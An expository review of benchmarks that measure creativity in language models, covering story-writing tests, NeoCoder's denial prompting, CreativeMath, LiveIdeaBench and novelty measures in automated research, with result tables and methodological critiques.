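The Torrance Test of Creative Writing assesses a finished story instead of a list of ideas, but keeps the names of the four Torrance scores. To create it, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (*Art or Artifice?*, 2023) asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would judge each of the four qualities in short fiction. They grouped the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests, and a story's score is the number it passes.

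Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and trained writers, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another 12 from one-sentence summaries of the published stories. Three experts read each story without knowing its source. The table gives the percentage of their answers that were "yes".

| Score | What the story must do | *New Yorker* | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
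|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Speed up and slow down time appropriately | 94 | 53 | 61 | 8 |
| Fluency | Balance scenes with summary | 92 | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Fluency | Use metaphor, idiom or allusion with skill | 89 | 36 | 14 | 6 |
| Fluency | Reach an ending that feels earned | 92 | 19 | 33 | 8 |
| Fluency | Form a coherent, satisfying whole | 92 | 33 | 56 | 22 |
| Flexibility | Present varied perspectives convincingly | 72 | 17 | 19 | 8 |
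| Flexibility | Balance inner life with outward action | 92 | 19 | 36 | 17 |
| Flexibility | Take surprising but fitting turns | 89 | 19 | 31 | 11 |
| Originality | Give an average reader a new idea | 75 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Originality | Avoid clichés | 92 | 44 | 19 | 3 |
| Originality | Show originality of form | 64 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Elaboration | Make its world believable to the senses | 94 | 42 | 58 | 17 |
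| Elaboration | Develop each character as far as needed | 61 | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Elaboration | Carry meaning beneath the surface | 89 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| | **Average** | 85 | 28 | 30 | 9 |

The published stories led on every test, and the experts ranked them first of their group of four in 89 per cent of cases.

The five fluency tests mostly assess craft and, despite the name, none measures the number of ideas. Several of the other tests also assess craft. A well-made story that failed all three originality tests could still score 11 out of 14, so the total measures quality more than novelty.

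The procedure may also have made the models' stories worse. The models tended to write less than requested, so the researchers had them expand each story, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the published one. Some experts later complained that the models' stories became repetitive or dragged on after the climax, and repeated expansion could cause both faults.

The experts agreed only moderately on single tests (an average of 0.41 after correcting for chance), but their total scores correlated at 0.69. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which uses the tests to generate literary reviews, takes this as support for applying all 14 as a set. But much of the agreement may come from the large gap between published and model stories. Even if the experts agreed only on the average score for each of the four sources, their totals would still correlate at 0.69 if single totals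 varied around those averages with a standard deviation of about 2.7 tests. The study shows that the tests can distinguish magazine fiction from the model fiction of 2023, but it doesn't show that they can rank two good stories.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also warn that their tests may reflect the tastes of Western literary fiction. A story can lose points for deliberately keeping to a single viewpoint or withholding a neat ending.

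### Newer models and automatic marking

The three models in that study are long out of date. Tutone and colleagues found that newer models roughly matched Reddit users, while Saakyan and colleagues found that newer models fell short of *New Yorker* writers. Models may therefore have caught up with amateurs but not with leading professionals. Giving the 14 tests to current models, amateurs and professionals would check this more directly.

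Expert marking took half an hour and cost about $20 per story, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried the three models as judges. The models' verdicts agreed with the experts' no better than chance.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, got better results by having the judge compare a model's story with a published story on the same plot. For each test, the judge rates the model's story on a five-point scale from significantly worse to significantly better. It does this twice, swapping the order of the stories, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. A story passes if, on average, the judge rates it no more than slightly worse than the published one.

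With Claude 3.5 as the judge, the resulting scores put pairs of model stories in the same order as the experts 75 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent without the reference. That is an improvement of four pairs out of only 36 (three for each of 12 plots). Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that agreed best with human rankings, which may have inflated the agreement.

*CreativityPrism* keeps only five of the 14 tests: the three on originality and those on varied perspectives and earned endings. Experts had agreed at least moderately on all five, and an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, passed the alternative annotator test on each. This makes the automatic scores more trustworthy, but they no longer cover elaboration.

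### Programs with forbidden techniques

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, built NeoCoder from 199 problems on the programming-contest site Codeforces, with 30 correct human solutions to each. Their method, denial prompting, forbids familiar techniques one by one:

1. GPT-4 solves a problem and lists the techniques in its program, such as a for loop or a hash map (a table for looking up values).
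2. The software picks one of these techniques at random and adds a rule against it to the problem.
3. GPT-4 solves the new version, and the cycle repeats up to five times. One resulting task is to split a list of numbers into pairs without a hash map or a while loop.
4. The model under evaluation attempts every version. A program is valid if it passes the problem's test cases and uses no forbidden technique.
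5. GPT-4 lists the techniques in that program. Novelty is the share of them that appear in none of the 30 human solutions.
6. A valid program scores its novelty and an invalid one scores zero. The average over all problems is the NeoGauge score.

If a valid program uses three techniques and only one of them, recursion (a function calling itself), is absent from the human solutions, the program scores 1/3. A program that fails a test case scores 0.

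The next table shows GPT-4's results as percentages. The last column is the NeoGauge score divided by the share of valid programs, which gives the average novelty of the valid programs.

| Techniques forbidden | Valid programs | Novelty, all programs | NeoGauge | Novelty, valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 25 |
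| 3 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | – |
| 5 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 | – |

With five techniques forbidden, none of GPT-4's programs was valid, yet an evaluator who looked only at novelty over all programs would rate it most creative there. Forbidding techniques does seem to have made the valid programs more novel (last column), but only about three programs were valid by the third ban.

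The rise in novelty may have little to do with creativity. The human programmers had no banned techniques, so a technique can be missing from their solutions because an ordinary loop was easier. Recursion, a standard textbook technique, counts as new if none of the 30 programmers used it.

Lu, Wang and colleagues also tried four methods for improving reasoning. Self-correction and planning produced more valid programs but not more novel ones. A tree search that explored many partial programs raised novelty but barely improved the combined score.

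NeoCoder is still in use. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025), for example, adopts both its validity and novelty scores. But GPT-4's low scores are weak evidence about current models. All 199 problems came from the easiest level on Codeforces, which is no longer difficult for the leading models, and newer models may have trained on published solutions. The bans are also based on techniques GPT-4 tends to use, so they may not affect a newer model that prefers others.

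*CreativeBench* (2026) updates the approach with automatically generated coding challenges. One set requires models to combine familiar ideas, and the other requires them to explore alternatives under constraints. The score is again the product of quality and novelty. Larger models were much better at combining ideas but improved less at exploration. Their programs were correct more often but differed less from known ones.

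### A second way to solve a problem

CreativeMath applies a similar idea to mathematics. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, took problems and solutions from a website for competition mathematicians. The model receives a problem with one or more known solutions and has to solve it differently. A solution would count as different if, for example, it used geometry instead of algebra, was much simpler, or covered more cases.

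GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then judge the answer in three stages. All three judges must accept it as correct. At least two must find it different from the solutions the tested model was given. Finally, the judges compare it with any known solutions the model was not given.

Some results for 2024 models were:

| Model | Correct | Correct and new | New, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
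| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% | 49% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 30% | 49% |

GPT-4o had the highest score of the ten models on MATH, a standard mathematics test, but about half of its correct answers repeated a known approach. Skill at solving problems was evidently not enough to produce a different solution on request. Gemini 1.5 Pro's top result on this task should be treated with some caution, because the model was also one of the judges. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* notes that models can recognise and prefer their own text.

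On average across the models, about 95 per cent of the new solutions also differed from every known human solution. The reference set is too small to support Ye and colleagues' view that this is a sign models can go beyond existing human knowledge. Of the 400 problems, 246 had only one known solution. Each problem appeared once for every number of known solutions the model could be shown, from one to all of them, which made 605 trials. In 400 of those trials the model had seen every known solution, so any solution judged new automatically differed from all of them.

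They also conclude that harder problems encourage creativity. The share of correct solutions that were new rose from 55 per cent on the easiest contest, for middle-school pupils, to 83 per cent on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. However, the share did not rise steadily across the five contests with short answers, staying between 54 and 63 per cent. It jumped to between 77 and 83 per cent on the three contests that require proofs.

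The judges may have been too lenient on proofs. They had to check whether a solution led to the same result as the references, but a proof problem usually states the result in the question. The models scored about 36 per cent on the AIME, which has numerical answers, and 35 per cent on the far harder Olympiad. If the judges accepted invalid proofs, some of the solutions counted as novel were probably wrong.

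Models have since moved from contest problems to research. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. An open problem has no known solution to copy, so any correct answer is new and is stronger evidence of novelty than CreativeMath can provide, although the method may still be a routine one that nobody had tried.

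Finding a good problem is another kind of mathematical creativity. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026), an agent built on a language model proposed 665 problems in differential geometry. Human reviewers, whose judgment no answer key could replace, found that many were unknown to experts and worth studying.

### Scientific ideas from one keyword

LiveIdeaBench covers the stage of research before anyone can check whether an idea works. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a model one keyword, such as "meiosis", and ask for a scientific idea in no more than 100 words. The 1,180 keywords come from 22 disciplines.

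The judges come from a panel of ten leading models, with no more than two from any developer, and no model judges its own ideas. Each idea receives five scores out of 10:

- Originality, feasibility and clarity are each the average of ratings from three randomly chosen judges.
- Fluency measures how much a model's ideas for the same keyword differ. A judge gives 1 if two ideas are academically identical and 10 if they address completely different problems.
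- Flexibility is the 30th percentile of the model's average score across keywords, so it rewards consistent results across topics.

Fluency and flexibility again differ from the Torrance scores of the same names. Fluency here is what this subject's other studies usually call diversity.

The results, for models available in early 2025, include:

| Model | Originality | Feasibility | Fluency | Average of all five |
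|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 8.06 | 5.70 | 7.48 | 7.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.84 | 6.52 | 6.63 | 7.18 |
| QwQ-32B-preview | 6.87 | 6.10 | 7.49 | 6.93 |
| o3-mini-high | 7.52 | 5.86 | 5.27 | 6.44 |

Ruan and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.36, between these averages and scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability. They highlight QwQ-32B-preview, a small open model that did almost as well as Claude despite much lower general ability. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had the opposite pattern.

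QwQ scored higher overall than o3-mini-high largely because its ideas for the same keyword varied more. On the separate scores, o3-mini-high's ideas were more original and only slightly less feasible, so it would rank above QwQ if those two scores were averaged equally. The weak link with general ability may therefore depend partly on how much the overall score rewards variety.

The judges do not search the literature, so they assess originality only against their own knowledge. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that judges may misread concepts beyond that knowledge. They compared the judges with human experts in one field, partial differential equations, and found encouraging agreement, especially on originality. Newer systems may still lack sufficient knowledge of where ideas come from. In *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026), the best system scored only 27.3 per cent on questions about how scientific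 ideas developed from earlier work.

### How finely to compare ideas

In automated research, a model can test its idea by running an experiment. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested six models on a task from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Each model received a program that trains a small language model and had 100 attempts to improve the program. After each change, the software trained the small model again and measured how well it predicted unseen text. The software kept the change only if the result improved.

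The researchers measured usefulness as the share of changes kept. They measured novelty by comparing each change with the model's earlier ones at two levels of detail. At the finer level, a change was new if the model had not already set the same variables to the same values. At the coarser level, it was new only if the model had not already altered that variable or combination of variables.

Suppose a model makes these five changes:

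| Change | New as an exact change? | New set of variables? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate to 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rate to 0.03 | Yes | No |
| Batch size to 64 | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rate to 0.02 again | No | No |
| Learning rate to 0.04 and batch size to 32 | Yes | Yes |

Its novelty is 4/5, or 0.8, for exact changes and 3/5, or 0.6, for variables. The actual results were:

| Model | Share kept | Novelty of exact changes | Novelty of variables |
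|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.5 ties for first place on exact changes because it rarely repeated a value. But it comes last on variables because it explored few new directions and kept adjusting the same settings, at one point for 13 attempts in a row. Reporting only one of these scores could make the model look either highly inventive or repetitive.

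The same problem affects other measures. NeoCoder treats two programs as sharing a technique if both use recursion, even when they use it quite differently. CreativeMath's judges have to decide how different a second solution must be to count as new.

The coarser score seemed to predict research success better. Its correlation with a model's final improvement was 0.79, compared with 0.27 for the score based on exact changes. But with only six models on one task, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.98. Changes to new sets of variables made up 37 per cent of attempts and produced 63 per cent of the total improvement. Timing could explain some of this, because new variables and easy gains are both more common early in a run.

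Models that kept a larger share of their changes tended to improve less overall (correlation −0.63), though this too could easily be due to chance. That share counts a tiny gain the same as a large one, so usefulness scores can also depend on the unit of measurement.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues used outside knowledge as a third reference set. They counted an idea as new unless the model's written reasoning credited a specific source and the change stayed within what that source supported. Scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for the four models whose reasoning they could read. This is a weak test of novelty because a model can use a standard technique without mentioning its source.

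### Objections and replies

Scores from different tasks have no common unit. A NeoGauge score of 1.4 per cent and a LiveIdeaBench score of 7.2 cannot show whether a model is better at coding creatively or at proposing research. *CreativityPrism* puts its metrics on a common scale, but the same number can still mean an ordinary result on one task and an outstanding one on another. It recommends choosing the task and dimension closest to one's interest and using only those scores. Those scores are enough to choose a model for one job. To compare a model's abilities across jobs, one could use its rank among the same set of models on each task.

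As fixed reference solutions age, they can make newer models look more or less novel than they are. *CreativityPrism* warns that newer models may look more novel because they learned from text written after the reference set. They may also have learned the reference solutions, which would help them repeat those solutions or, if asked for something different, avoid them.

LiveIdeaBench updates its keywords every month and its judges as models improve, so scores from different periods are not directly comparable, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. Retesting a fixed set of older models after each update would help. If these unchanged models score higher, the test has become easier or the judges more lenient.

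Critics can also object that a high score on these measures may reflect skill rather than creativity. A model that writes more valid programs has more chances to earn a novelty score above zero. Reporting novelty only among valid answers, as CreativeMath does, removes much of this advantage but not all of it, because a stronger model's valid answers include answers to harder problems, which may allow more or fewer solutions. Comparing models only on the problems that both solved would be fairer.

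The strongest argument for a broad composite is that if most creative tasks share a single factor, as in AGC-Bench, an average over dozens of them helps predict performance on any one. The average is also less noisy than a score based on 36 pairs of stories or three valid programs. For an untested task, a composite is probably the best available guide.

But a composite can also hide differences that matter for one job, such as Kimi K2.5's lead in problem-solving. A larger task-specific test would reduce the noise without adding irrelevant tasks. To compare the two approaches, researchers could score the same models on a composite and on a coding test of similar length, then have experienced programmers judge new programs by each model. The better measure for coding is the one that better predicts the programmers' judgments, though the result may differ for fiction or mathematics.

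### What a task-specific measure should state

Readers can interpret a task-specific score only if its designers state:

- the exact task, including the prompt, the model's settings, the number of attempts and whether the model knew how it would be scored;
- the size, source and date of the reference set, and whether the model could have trained on it;
- how different two outputs must be to count as different, preferably with results at a second level of detail;
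- how they checked usefulness and how often the check is wrong, including, for a model judge, its agreement with experts and whether it rated its own work;
- the success rate and the novelty of successful outputs, separately from any combined score;
- results for people who worked under the same conditions, if the designers compare models with people;
- the kind of work the score should predict, with evidence from work outside the test.
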